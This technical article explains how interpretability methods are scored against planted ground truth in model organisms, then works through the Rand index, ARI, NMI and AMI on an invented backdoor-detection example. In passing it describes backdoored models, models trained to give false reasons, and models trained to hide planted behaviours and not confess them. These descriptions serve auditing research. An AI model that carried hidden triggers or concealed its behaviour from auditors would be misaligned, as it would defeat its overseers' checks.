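# Scoring interpretability methods against planted ground truth in model organisms

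## Models with known mechanisms and how a method's answer is compared with them

Interpretability research studies how neural networks turn inputs into outputs. This is hard to see because the computation depends on millions or billions of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and no engineer chose individually. Researchers have developed many methods that take a network and return an account of part of its computation, such as which components matter for a task or which groups of components work together. In an ordinary trained model, there is usually nothing to check this account against.

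Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, describe the problem for circuits, a circuit being the part of a network that carries out one particular task. A good test of circuits would tell true ones from false ones. To find out whether a test does that, somebody needs a supply of true circuits, and for the models that interest people nobody has one. Some researchers fall back on circuits that humans worked out by hand, which take a lot of labour and may be wrong. Others measure faithfulness: they switch off everything outside the proposed circuit (in practice, they often overwrite each component with its value on some other input) and see how much of the behaviour remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, write this as

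f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the margin between the network's scores for two candidate answers, N is the whole network, C the circuit, and ∅ the network with every component switched off. An f of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full network's margin. That falls short of showing that the network really uses this circuit. Two different circuits could both reach 1, and as Gupta and colleagues note, there are several ways of switching components off, which give different results.

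To test an interpretability method against a known answer, researchers put a mechanism, a set of features or a behaviour into a model, run the method on that model, and compare its output with what they put in. What they put in is called the planted ground truth. A model built or trained to have a known property, so that others can test methods on it, is called a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice of biology. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for large language models deliberately fine-tuned to show a specific behaviour. The wider sense also includes much smaller networks, which the oldest tests of this kind use.

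### Four ways to plant an answer

**Toy networks.** A toy model is a small network trained on an artificial task whose solution researchers know, or think they know. A common example is the toy model of superposition. It compresses a list of numbers (the features) into fewer dimensions than there are features, and is trained to reconstruct the list: x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the smallest version, x has five features and the compressed representation has two dimensions, so W has two rows and five columns. Because most features are zero on any given input, the network can store more features than it has dimensions ("superposition"), and the columns of W often form the corners of a regular polygon.

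The researchers planted a task in this network but no mechanism, so the ground truth has to be inferred. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes five mechanisms, one per feature. Mechanism c is the matrix W with every column except column c set to zero. When only feature c is active, this matrix gives almost the same output as the whole of W. The five matrices add up exactly to W, and each has rank 1, which makes it as simple as a non-zero matrix can be. On these grounds the paper calls them "reasonable candidates" for the ground truth, and this careful wording is appropriate for inferred mechanisms.

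**Compiled transformers.** The compiler *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) builds transformers without training them. It converts a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. A transformer, the architecture of today's language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with MLP layers, which process each position separately. All the layers read from and add to a shared running vector, the residual stream. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to what attention and MLP layers can do.

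The compiler works in six steps. It traces the program into a graph of operations, from the input tokens to the output. It lists the values each operation could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. It then translates each operation separately, turning operations on single positions into MLP blocks and operations that gather information across positions into attention blocks. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each block comes after the blocks it depends on. It gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, and finally writes the weight matrices.

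One of the sample programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". For the input x, a, c, x the right outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, an MLP layer first sets a variable to 1 wherever the token is "x" and to 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages that variable over all positions up to the current one. The model's two other layers do nothing and are there only because the architecture needs them. A researcher testing a method on this model knows what each of the 14 dimensions in its residual stream is for: 12 hold the input, one holds the "is this an x" variable, and one holds the answer.

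**Transformers trained to follow a circuit.** Gupta and colleagues point out that compiled models have mostly zero weights and activations (the values computed on a given input), contain no superposition, and use only a small part of their capacity. A method could therefore do well or badly on them for reasons that would not apply to a trained network. InterpBench keeps the known circuits and replaces the compiled weights with trained ones.

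It builds on a technique called interchange intervention training. The researchers first decide which component of a new transformer will represent each step of the circuit. They then take two inputs, a base and a source, and run the original program on the base, but replace the value at one step with the value that step would have had on the source. They make the corresponding replacement in the transformer, and training penalises any difference between the two outputs. Training on many pairs of inputs pushes each chosen component to perform its assigned step.

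However, this procedure can leave the "known" circuit incomplete. Suppose the circuit computes 3x + 2 and the network has three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. The training never intervenes on the other two, so they can compute part of the output. Gupta and colleagues' version, Strict Interchange Intervention Training, also penalizes the model if swapping the value of a component outside the circuit changes the output. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs. The collection now holds 86 models. 85 follow Tracr circuits, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found by hand in GPT-2, which works out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. In a retrospective page on *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta has since concluded that the approach does not scale, as it took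 "way too long" to get working even on Tracr's small programs.

**Language models with a planted behaviour.** To plant a behaviour in a larger model, researchers usually fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) plant decision rules this way in *Pando*. Each of their models answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car or whether to violate a safety policy, from ten named fields. The researchers draw a random decision tree of depth d, with d between 1 and 4. The tree uses d of the ten fields, and every path through it tests all d, so the rule depends on exactly those fields. They fine-tune the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples that follow the tree, and keep the resulting model only if its validation accuracy exceeds 95%.

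In an example tree of depth 3, the model answers yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. An auditor might learn this rule just by asking the model, which would barely test the auditor's interpretability tools. So Zhong and colleagues train their models in three versions. One gives the true reason after its answer, one gives only the answer, and one gives a false reason built from other fields (for instance, that the user lacked authorisation). They train 20 models for each combination of three scenarios, four depths and three versions, or 720 in total.

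Other teams plant habits, called quirks. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) defines a quirk as a trigger (the context that sets it off) and a reaction. One quirk makes a model bring up submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. The team instils quirks with sample conversations, invented documents that convey the quirk indirectly, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and found that the choice of training method strongly affects how easily an interpretability method finds the quirk. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers 56 models that cover 14 planted behaviours, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. Its team also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

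A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, typically something rare. The Gaperon language models have harmless backdoors. When an English prompt ends in a certain three-word phrase of mock Latin, the model continues in French, and a different phrase makes it continue in German. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of up to 99%. According to *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), the developers injected the backdoors into models of one, eight and 24 billion parameters during pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, rather than during later fine-tuning.

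How much researchers know about these models varies, because each answer key covers only the level of detail that someone planted. They know every weight in a Tracr model and which component performs which step in an InterpBench model. For Pando, they know the rule and the fields it uses, but fine-tuning determined how the model computes it, and Zhong and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the model contains a decision tree. Gaperon's developers chose a phrase and a response, and other researchers then had to work out what happens in between.

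### What methods return

Interpretability methods also give answers of different shapes, and a score has to fit the shape.

Some methods return a partition, a division of items into non-overlapping groups. The items may be prompts, neurons or pieces of the weights. Activation clustering, which Antoun and colleagues list among the existing defences against backdoors, groups inputs by the activations they produce, in the hope that the poisoned ones end up together. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) uses a toy network that computes a Boolean formula. The formula's clauses supply the planted groups, and a standard clustering algorithm is applied to the inner products between hidden-layer vectors to try to recover them. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, groups small pieces of a network's weight matrices into mechanisms.

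Methods for finding circuits return a list of edges (connections between components) ranked by how much each seems to matter. When the true circuit is known, as in InterpBench, researchers can check whether its edges rank near the top.

Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of directions and reconstruct each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. The hope is that each direction represents a single concept. Antoun and colleagues looked for directions that are active on triggered prompts but inactive on ordinary translation requests and general training text.

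The last kind of answer is a hypothesis in words. In Pando, one language model reads ten of the test model's decisions and the output of an interpretability tool, then writes a rule that might explain the decisions. A second language model applies that rule to the remaining 90 inputs. In AuditBench, an investigating agent produces ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a classifier judges whether any guess matches it.

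The adjusted Rand index (ARI) and normalized mutual information (NMI), the two best-known scores for comparing groupings, measure how closely two partitions of the same items agree, ignoring what the groups are called. They do not suit a dictionary of directions, because several directions can be active on one prompt and the groups would overlap. They are also unsuitable for scoring a circuit's edges. A circuit does partition the edges into those inside it and those outside, but it matters which group is which. ARI and NMI would give a perfect score to a method that labelled every true edge "outside" and every false edge "inside".

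### The contingency table

To compare two partitions, one counts the items their groups share. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard notation for two partitions of N items. The first, here the planted one, has groups u₁ to uᵣ, and aᵢ is the number of items in uᵢ. The second, here the method's answer, has groups v₁ to v_c, and bⱼ is the number of items in vⱼ. The contingency table has a row for each planted group and a column for each recovered group. The cell in row i and column j holds nᵢⱼ, the number of items in both uᵢ and vⱼ. Row i adds up to aᵢ, column j to bⱼ, and the whole table to N.

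If the method recovers the planted partition perfectly, every row and every column has exactly one non-zero cell. Two or more non-zero cells in a row mean that the method has split a planted group, and two or more in a column mean that it has mixed planted groups together. Both errors can occur in the same table. The order of the columns does not matter, and the table records how many items fall in each cell but not which ones. These counts are enough to compute ARI and NMI.

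In an invented example, a researcher has a language model with a backdoor and 100 prompts, 90 ordinary and 10 containing the trigger. Real triggers can be much rarer, as in the ordinary training mixture that Antoun and colleagues used for their autoencoders, where about 0.02% of the examples had one. Three methods sort the 100 prompts into groups without using the labels.

Method A puts everything in one group.

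| Planted group | A1 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 90 |
| Triggered | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Method B isolates all ten triggered prompts, but splits the ordinary ones into three groups of 30.

| Planted group | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Triggered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

Method C isolates five of the triggered prompts and leaves the other 95 prompts together.

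| Planted group | C1 | C2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Triggered | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Which method did best for someone looking for the backdoor? In a real audit, that person would not have the row labels and would see only each column as a pile of prompts to read.

Method A returns the auditor's original pile undivided. Method B returns four piles, and all ten prompts in the smallest contain the same strange phrase. The auditor may lose some time on the other three, perhaps looking for a difference between them that has nothing to do with the backdoor, but the trigger is easy to see. Method C also produces a small pile containing only triggered prompts, but it has just five of the ten. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, five examples are probably enough to spot it, and a text search will find the other five. If the trigger is less specific,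 such as a topic, five examples may not be enough to identify it, and an auditor who simply deletes the suspicious pile leaves half of the triggered prompts in place. For this purpose, B is best, C is second, and A is useless.

Someone who wanted to recover the whole planted partition could reasonably prefer C. It has the right number of groups and misplaces only five prompts, whereas B splits a group that contains nine tenths of the data. Any score that reduces each table to a single number sets how much B's needless splits count relative to C's five missed triggers, whether or not the person who chose the score intended a particular weighting.

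## The case for counting pairs: the Rand index and its adjusted form

A method returns groups without labels, so to count method B's mistakes we first have to decide which of its four piles corresponds to which planted group. One solution is to pick the matching that gives the fewest errors. Chacón (2019), in *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance*, examines the resulting score, which is the smallest share of items that must be relabelled to make the method's grouping identical to the planted one. That share is 5% for method C, 10% for A and 60% for B. Only one of B's three ordinary piles can be matched to the ordinary group, so the 60 prompts in the other two count as errors. The score ignores how unmatched prompts are arranged, so B would also get 60% if it had split those 60 prompts into piles of one.

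Counting pairs removes the need to match the method's groups to the planted ones. In both the planted partition and the method's partition, any two prompts are either in the same group or in different groups, whatever the groups are called. The comparison works for any number of groups in either partition, and it includes every prompt, since each of the 100 forms a pair with the 99 others. This suits methods that sort neurons or pieces of weight matrices into mechanisms, because these methods may well return more or fewer groups than the researchers planted.

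### The Rand index

William Rand proposed the best-known score of this kind in 1971. The Rand index (RI) is the number of pairs on which the two partitions agree, divided by the total number of pairs. The partitions agree on a pair if both put its two items in the same group or both put them in different groups. N items form M = N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the 100 prompts form 4,950.

| Method | Together in both | Together only in the planted partition | Together only in the method's partition | Apart in both | RI |
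|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,050 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0.818 |
| B | 1,350 | 2,700 | 0 | 900 | 0.455 |
| C | 4,025 | 25 | 450 | 450 | 0.904 |

Method A puts every pair together. That is right for the 4,005 pairs of ordinary prompts and the 45 pairs of triggered ones, but wrong for the 900 mixed pairs, which have one prompt of each kind (90 × 10). Method B gets all 900 mixed pairs right, but its three ordinary piles wrongly separate 2,700 pairs of ordinary prompts (3 × 30 × 30), more than half of all the pairs. Method C gets 450 mixed pairs right by separating five triggered prompts from the 90 ordinary ones. It gets the other 450 wrong because it leaves the remaining five triggered prompts with the ordinary ones, and 25 more wrong because it separates the five triggered prompts it found from the five it missed.

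Chacón considers RI's simple interpretation one of its important features. RI is the probability that the two partitions agree about a randomly chosen pair of prompts. Method A's 0.818 is correct in that sense, but it is useless to someone looking for a backdoor, because A found nothing and still outscored a method that isolated every triggered prompt. A scores well because 82% of the pairs belong together in the planted partition, and a method can get all of those right by putting all the prompts in one group without examining them.

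When partitions have many small groups, most pairs belong apart, and two partitions can easily agree on those pairs. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, compare a clustering of 336 bacterial proteins into four groups with the eight classes that biologists assign them to. RI is 0.89. Of the pairs on which the partitions agree, 13,398 are together in both and 36,567 are apart in both. Warrens and van der Hoef regard this as typical, and say that RI usually falls between 0.70 and 1.00. RI can be this high even when the partitions agree only by chance. Two random divisions of 100 neurons into 20 groups of five have an average RI of 0.92.

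### Subtracting what chance would give

Chacón credits the standard repair to Hubert and Arabie, who published it in 1985. They rescaled the index so that chance agreement averages 0 and perfect agreement gives 1:

adjusted index = (index − expected index) / (maximum index − expected index)

The expected index depends on how chance is defined. Hubert and Arabie used the permutation model, which *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations* (Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson, 2026) sets out formally. In this model, the planted labels stay fixed and the method's labels are shuffled among the items, with every order equally likely. For method C, this means randomly assigning 95 "C1" labels and five "C2" labels to the 100 prompts. Shuffling changes which prompts are in each group but not the group sizes.

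The derivation needs three sums, all of which come from the cells (nᵢⱼ), row totals (aᵢ) and column totals (bⱼ) of the contingency table.

- T = Σᵢⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1)/2, the number of pairs that are together in both partitions.
- P = Σᵢ aᵢ(aᵢ − 1)/2, the number of pairs that are together in the planted partition.
- Q = Σⱼ bⱼ(bⱼ − 1)/2, the number of pairs that are together in the method's partition.

The number of pairs apart in both is M − P − Q + T. (Subtracting P and Q removes the pairs in T twice, so T has to go back in once.) Adding the T pairs that are together in both and dividing by M gives

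RI = (M + 2T − P − Q) / M

Sundqvist, Chiquet and Rigaill (2020) point out in *Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index* that only T depends on how the two partitions overlap. P, Q and M depend on the group sizes, which the shuffle doesn't change. Correcting RI for chance therefore only requires correcting T, so the credit RI gives for pairs kept apart doesn't affect the adjusted score. Warrens and van der Hoef make the same point with the Dice index, 2T/(P + Q), which gives no credit for such pairs but becomes exactly the same score when corrected for chance.

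How large would T be after a random shuffle? Take one of the P pairs that are together in the planted partition. Its two items now hold two of the N labels, drawn at random. Of the M ways to draw two labels, Q give two that match, so the pair ends up together with probability Q/M. There are P such pairs, and expected values add up even when the events are not independent. Hence

E(T) = PQ / M

T also has a maximum. A pair that is together in both partitions is together in each of them, so T cannot exceed P or Q, and therefore cannot exceed their average, (P + Q)/2. It reaches the average only if T, P and Q are all equal, and then the two partitions are identical except for the names of their groups. Putting the pieces together gives the adjusted Rand index:

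ARI = (T − PQ/M) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/M)

*Adjusted Concordance Index* (Amodio, d'Ambrosio and colleagues, 2015) gives an example small enough to check by hand. One partition of four items groups 1, 2 and 4 and leaves 3 alone. The other groups 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. The partitions agree on three of the six pairs, so RI is 0.5. The first partition puts three pairs together (P = 3) and the second puts two together (Q = 2), out of six pairs in total (M = 6). A random shuffle would therefore put PQ/M = 1 pair together in both partitions on average. ARI is 0 because the actual partitions also share just one such pair, items 1 and 4.

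For the three methods in the backdoor example, P is always 4,050 and M is always 4,950.

| Method | T | Q | PQ/M | (P + Q)/2 | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,050 | 4,950 | 4,050.0 | 4,500.0 | 0 / 450.0 = 0 |
| B | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,104.5 | 2,700.0 | 245.5 / 1,595.5 = 0.154 |
| C | 4,025 | 4,475 | 3,661.4 | 4,262.5 | 363.6 / 601.1 = 0.605 |

### What the correction repaired

Method A's score has fallen from 0.818 to 0. Its labels are all the same, so shuffling them changes nothing and T always equals its expected value. A method that avoided the task in the opposite way, by putting each of the 100 prompts in its own group, would also score exactly 0, because T and Q would both be zero.

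The fixed zero matters most when methods return different numbers of groups. Chacón describes a 1986 test in which Milligan and Cooper gave items random class labels and ran hierarchical clustering, which produces a series of partitions from coarse to fine. No partition could have been right, so a good score should have stayed near zero throughout. Of the five scores they tried, only ARI did. The others changed with the number of groups, so a researcher using one of them could have mistaken a finer partition for a better one.

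Lippitt and colleagues explain why the adjusted index averages exactly zero under the permutation model. The model holds the group sizes fixed at those in the data, so the expected value and the maximum are the same for every shuffle. The adjustment therefore subtracts a constant and divides by a constant, which brings the average to zero. This definition of chance is somewhat artificial because, as Sundqvist and colleagues object, no clustering algorithm fixes its group sizes in advance. Other definitions of chance can give different scores.

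### What it left

B now scores higher than A, as it should. But C still scores far higher than B (0.605 against 0.154), although B isolated all ten triggered prompts and C isolated only five.

This is partly because the number of pairs in a group grows roughly with the square of its size. The ordinary group supplies 4,005 of the 4,050 pairs in P, so splitting it lowers the score far more than losing half of the triggered group does, even after subtracting chance agreement.

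The rest of C's lead over B comes from the denominator. C exceeds its chance level by 364 pairs and B by 245, so C's surplus is about one and a half times B's. C's ARI is almost four times B's, because the formula divides C's surplus by 601 and B's by 1,595. B's divisor is large because the formula sets the maximum at 2,700 pairs. B puts only 1,350 pairs together in total, so T could not exceed 1,350 with groups of these sizes.

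Lippitt and colleagues discuss a version of ARI with a different maximum, the smaller of P and Q. It equals 1 whenever one partition can be turned into the other just by splitting groups. B's only error was splitting a planted group, so it would score 1, while C would score 364/389, or 0.936. This reverses the ranking of B and C, although the counts and the definition of chance are unchanged. The new maximum is too lenient, even if an auditor might prefer the ranking it gives here. Fifty piles of two prompts each would also score 1 if no pile mixed ordinary and triggered prompts, and reading fifty piles is hardly better than reading the hundred prompts. The usual maximum treats such needless splits as errors.

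### Reading the number

An ARI of 0.154 does not mean that the partitions agree on 15% of pairs. Chacón calls the loss of a plain interpretation the most notable drawback of the correction, and doubts that anyone can easily tell what an ARI of 0.78 means.

Cohen's kappa makes the adjusted Rand index (ARI) somewhat easier to interpret. Psychologists use kappa to measure how well two raters agree when they sort the same cases using the same set of categories. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. *On the Equivalence of Cohen's Kappa and the Hubert-Arabie Adjusted Rand Index* (Warrens, 2008) showed that ARI is kappa applied to pairs of items. Each pair is a case, the two partitions are the raters, and the categories are "together" and "apart".

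For method B, the planted partition rates 4,050 of the 4,950 pairs "together" and B rates 1,350 of them "together". Two raters who used the categories that often, but independently of each other, would agree on

(4,050 × 1,350 + 900 × 3,600) / 4,950² = 0.355

of the pairs. The first product is for pairs that both call "together", and the second for pairs that both call "apart". B's actual agreement is its RI, 0.455, so kappa is (0.455 − 0.355)/(1 − 0.355), which is 0.154 once the rounding is undone. B has covered about 15% of the distance from chance agreement to complete agreement.

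However, chance agreement is 0.355 for B and 0.757 for C, so a random division of the prompts into groups of 95 and five would, on average, have a much higher RI than B's successful search for the trigger. For this reason, Chacón warns that an ARI of 0.82 for one comparison need not mean closer agreement than 0.73 for another. This applies even when the answer key is the same, as it is for B and C, because chance agreement depends on the sizes of the groups each method returns.

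ARI is negative when the partitions agree on fewer pairs than they would on average after a shuffle. *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size* (Chacón and Rastrojo, 2020) gives −1/2 as the lowest possible value. Three items are enough to reach it, if the planted partition groups the first with the second and the method groups the first with the third. Each partition then joins one pair, which the other separates. The minimum is higher when there are more groups, and with five on each side it is about −0.385. If either partition has only one group, ARI cannot go below 0. In one of the paper's examples, 13 items are split into five groups on each side and no pair is together in both partitions, yet ARI is only −0.164. A score of −0.2 can therefore be close to the worst possible result, even though 0.2 is far from the best.

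Chance alone often produces slightly negative ARI values. Suppose method C had isolated five ordinary prompts instead of five triggered ones. Its RI would still be 0.742, but its ARI would be −0.060, the lowest possible for groups of those sizes. Randomly shuffling C's labels would give this result about 58% of the time, because most sets of five prompts contain no triggered ones. The average ARI over all shuffles is still zero, because the less common shuffles that put triggered prompts in the small group score above zero.

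Amodio and colleagues consider negative values uninteresting and suggest setting them to zero in their own index, which extends ARI to clusterings where an item can belong partly to several groups. This is harmless when reporting a single result. But if a researcher did it to every run before averaging, a method that guesses at random would score above zero on average, whereas the correction was designed to make that average zero.

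## The case for counting shared information: NMI and adjusted mutual information

Suppose the auditor draws one of the 100 prompts at random and guesses whether it contains the trigger. Since 90 of them are ordinary, "ordinary" is a good guess but not a certain one. Knowing which of the method's piles the prompt came from may reduce the uncertainty, and information-based scores measure by how much. Like pair counts, these scores need only the contingency table and don't require anyone to match piles to planted groups.

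### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures doubt as entropy. For the planted partition U, whose group i holds aᵢ of the N items, the entropy is

H(U) = −Σᵢ (aᵢ/N) log(aᵢ/N)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the doubt about one toss of a fair coin. (The base has no effect on the final scores, which are ratios.) Each group contributes its share of the items multiplied by −log of that share, which is large when the group is rare. An ordinary prompt carries 0.152 bits and a triggered one 3.322 bits, so

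H(U) = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits

The ten triggered prompts account for 71% of this total but only 45 (about 1%) of the 4,050 pairs that belong together in the planted partition.

Mutual information (MI) is the reduction in doubt about one partition that comes from knowing the other, as Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, explain. On the contingency table it is

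MI = Σᵢⱼ (nᵢⱼ/N) log( N nᵢⱼ / (aᵢ bⱼ) )

where empty cells count as zero. Each term compares the number of items in a cell with aᵢbⱼ/N, the number that would be there if the two partitions had nothing to do with each other. MI also equals H(U) minus the average entropy of the planted labels inside the method's piles, and that form is easier to work with here.

Method A puts every prompt in one pile, which removes none of the doubt about the planted labels, so its MI is 0. Method B's piles are all pure, so knowing a prompt's pile removes all the doubt, and the MI is the full 0.469 bits. Method C's small pile is also pure, but its large pile has five triggered prompts among 95, which leaves 0.297 bits of doubt. Weighted by that pile's 0.95 share of the prompts, this is 0.283 bits, so C's MI is 0.469 − 0.283 = 0.186 bits, or 40% of the full amount.

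The main argument for counting information is that mutual information (MI) directly measures how much a method's groups reveal about a planted backdoor, which is what the researcher who planted it wants to know. MI also ranks the three methods as the auditor would, with B first, C second and A last.

MI cannot serve as the score on its own, however, because splitting a pile never lowers it. B would keep its 0.469 bits even if we kept halving its piles until every prompt was in a pile by itself.

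### Choosing what to divide by

The usual remedy is to divide MI by an upper bound that depends on the entropy of both partitions, which gives normalized mutual information (NMI), a score from 0 to 1. B's four piles have an entropy H(V) of 1.895 bits and C's two piles have 0.286 bits, so dividing by a bound that includes H(V) penalizes B for its extra piles.

*The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) lists six bounds from the literature. In increasing order, they are the minimum, geometric mean, arithmetic mean and maximum of H(U) and H(V), the logarithm of the larger number of groups, and the logarithm of N. Perfect recovery scores 1 with any of the first four. The last two are awkward for scoring against an answer key, because perfect recovery of the 90/10 partition would score only 0.47 with the fifth and 0.07 with the sixth.

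| Denominator | NMI of B | NMI of C |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.469 / 0.469 = 1.000 | 0.186 / 0.286 = 0.651 |
| Geometric mean | 0.469 / 0.943 = 0.497 | 0.186 / 0.366 = 0.509 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.469 / 1.182 = 0.397 | 0.186 / 0.378 = 0.494 |
| Maximum | 0.469 / 1.895 = 0.247 | 0.186 / 0.469 = 0.397 |

The minimum puts B well ahead, the geometric mean makes the two nearly equal, and the other two put C ahead. The means therefore behave differently on B and C, although the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, states that they behave in "qualitatively similar" ways and that there are no firm rules for choosing among them. The minimum has the same weakness as the lenient version of the adjusted Rand index, because it gives 1 to any answer that only splits planted groups.

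Unless stated otherwise, NMI here means the version that uses the arithmetic mean, which is scikit-learn's default. It ranks C above B, as ARI does, but by a much smaller margin. C scores 0.494 and B scores 0.397 on NMI, compared with 0.605 and 0.154 on ARI.

The gap is smaller because the two kinds of score penalize splitting a group differently. Cutting a group in half adds one bit of useless detail for each item in it, so the penalty in bits grows in proportion to the group's size. Halving the ordinary group would add 0.9 bits to H(V), nine times the 0.1 bits added by halving the triggered group. In pairs, halving the ordinary group separates 45 × 45 = 2,025, which is 81 times the 5 × 5 = 25 separated by halving the triggered group. B cut the ordinary group in three, which added 0.9 × log 3, or 1.43 bits. That penalty is still large enough to keep B behind C, even though the labels can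 be fully recovered from B's piles.

NMI also depends only on the relative sizes of the groups, not on the number of items, as Gates and Ahn point out. Doubling every cell of B's table leaves NMI at 0.397, while ARI moves slightly, from 0.154 to 0.156. NMI therefore gives the same score to a table of 20 items and a table of 20,000 with the same proportions, although only the smaller one could easily show some agreement by accident. Some people nonetheless see this independence from the number of items as an advantage.

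### A high score for doing nothing

Take 100 neurons with ten planted groups of ten, and a method that puts every neuron in its own group. It has found nothing. Yet anyone who knows the neuron knows its planted group, so MI reaches its maximum, H(U) = log 10. The method's own entropy is log 100, which is twice log 10, and therefore

NMI = log 10 / ((log 10 + 2 log 10)/2) = 1/1.5 = 0.667

The other denominators do not cure this. The minimum gives 1, the geometric mean 0.707 and the maximum 0.5. ARI gives 0.

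Suppose a second method sorts the same neurons into ten groups of ten, each with seven neurons from one planted group and one from each of three others. It recovers much of the planted grouping, but its NMI is 0.592, lower than that of the method that did nothing.

This extreme case is part of a general tendency for MI to rise by chance as the number of piles grows. MI is never negative, and it is zero only if every cell holds exactly aᵢbⱼ/N items, which whole-number counts rarely match. For example, C's pile of five would have to contain half a triggered prompt to be uninformative. Real piles hold slightly more or less than their proportional share, and MI counts each difference as information.

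Vinh and colleagues measured the effect by randomly assigning items to K groups, 10,000 times for each value of K, and comparing the results with a fixed "true" partition. Average NMI rose steadily with K, most clearly when there were few items per group. They conclude that a random answer with seven groups is more likely to get the higher score than a random answer with three. In the neuron example, a random division into ten groups of ten has an average NMI of 0.216.

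Chance agreement matters more in smaller tests. When the cells are not too small, the average MI of two unrelated partitions of N items into r and c groups is roughly 0.72 (r − 1)(c − 1)/N bits. According to the scikit-learn documentation, chance agreement can safely be ignored with more than a thousand items and fewer than ten groups. This is consistent with the formula, which gives an NMI of about 0.015 by chance alone for 1,000 items in nine equal groups on each side. It is not safe to ignore chance agreement with a hundred neurons or a few dozen pieces of a weight matrix.

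### Subtracting chance agreement

Vinh and colleagues apply the same repair, with the same shuffles, that Hubert and Arabie applied to the Rand index. If E(MI) is the average MI over all shuffles, the adjusted mutual information (AMI) is

AMI = (MI − E(MI)) / (mean of H(U) and H(V) − E(MI))

The mean can again be geometric or arithmetic, and the minimum or maximum can take its place.

E(MI) is the hard part to calculate. For ARI, the average number of shared pairs is simply PQ/M. MI contains the logarithm of each cell count, so its average depends on how likely every possible count is. Going through every possible contingency table would take far too long, but MI is a sum over cells, so we can average each cell's term separately, just as ARI's derivation treats each pair separately.

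After a shuffle, the bⱼ items in a recovered group are a random draw from all N, of which aᵢ belong to planted group i. The chance that exactly n of them do is

P(n) = C(aᵢ, n) × C(N − aᵢ, bⱼ − n) / C(N, bⱼ)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the odds of drawing n red balls from an urn without putting any back. Multiplying each possible contribution by its probability and adding up gives

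E(MI) = Σᵢⱼ Σₙ (n/N) log( N n / (aᵢ bⱼ) ) P(n)

Here n ranges from the smallest overlap the group sizes allow to the largest. For method C, the whole calculation fits in a small table because the number of triggered prompts in the pile of five determines all four cells.

| Triggered prompts in the pile of five | Probability | MI (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.584 | 0.0078 |
| 1 | 0.339 | 0.0034 |
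| 2 | 0.070 | 0.0244 |
| 3 | 0.0064 | 0.0599 |
| 4 | 0.00025 | 0.1100 |
| 5 | 0.0000033 | 0.1864 |

No outcome gives zero, and the average is 0.0078 bits. C's actual result is the last row, which a shuffle would produce about three times in a million. For B, with its four piles, the average is 0.0247 bits. Hence, with the arithmetic mean,

AMI of B = (0.4690 − 0.0247) / (1.1822 − 0.0247) = 0.384

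AMI of C = (0.1864 − 0.0078) / (0.3777 − 0.0078) = 0.483

Correcting for chance lowers each score by about 0.01 and doesn't change their order. Both methods found something that would almost never arise by chance, so the correction could do little to separate them. C scores higher because B is penalized for its extra piles, under AMI just as under NMI.

The correction matters a great deal for the neurons. If every neuron is in its own group, shuffling doesn't change the MI, so E(MI) equals MI and AMI is 0. The method with seven correct neurons in each group of ten gets an AMI of 0.479 and an ARI of 0.413, so both adjusted scores now rank it first.

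When Vinh and colleagues repeated their experiment with random groupings, average AMI stayed within 0.01 of zero for every K, even with only 30 items. Despite this average, AMI is still somewhat biased towards finer groupings when a researcher scores many random ones against a fixed key and picks the best.

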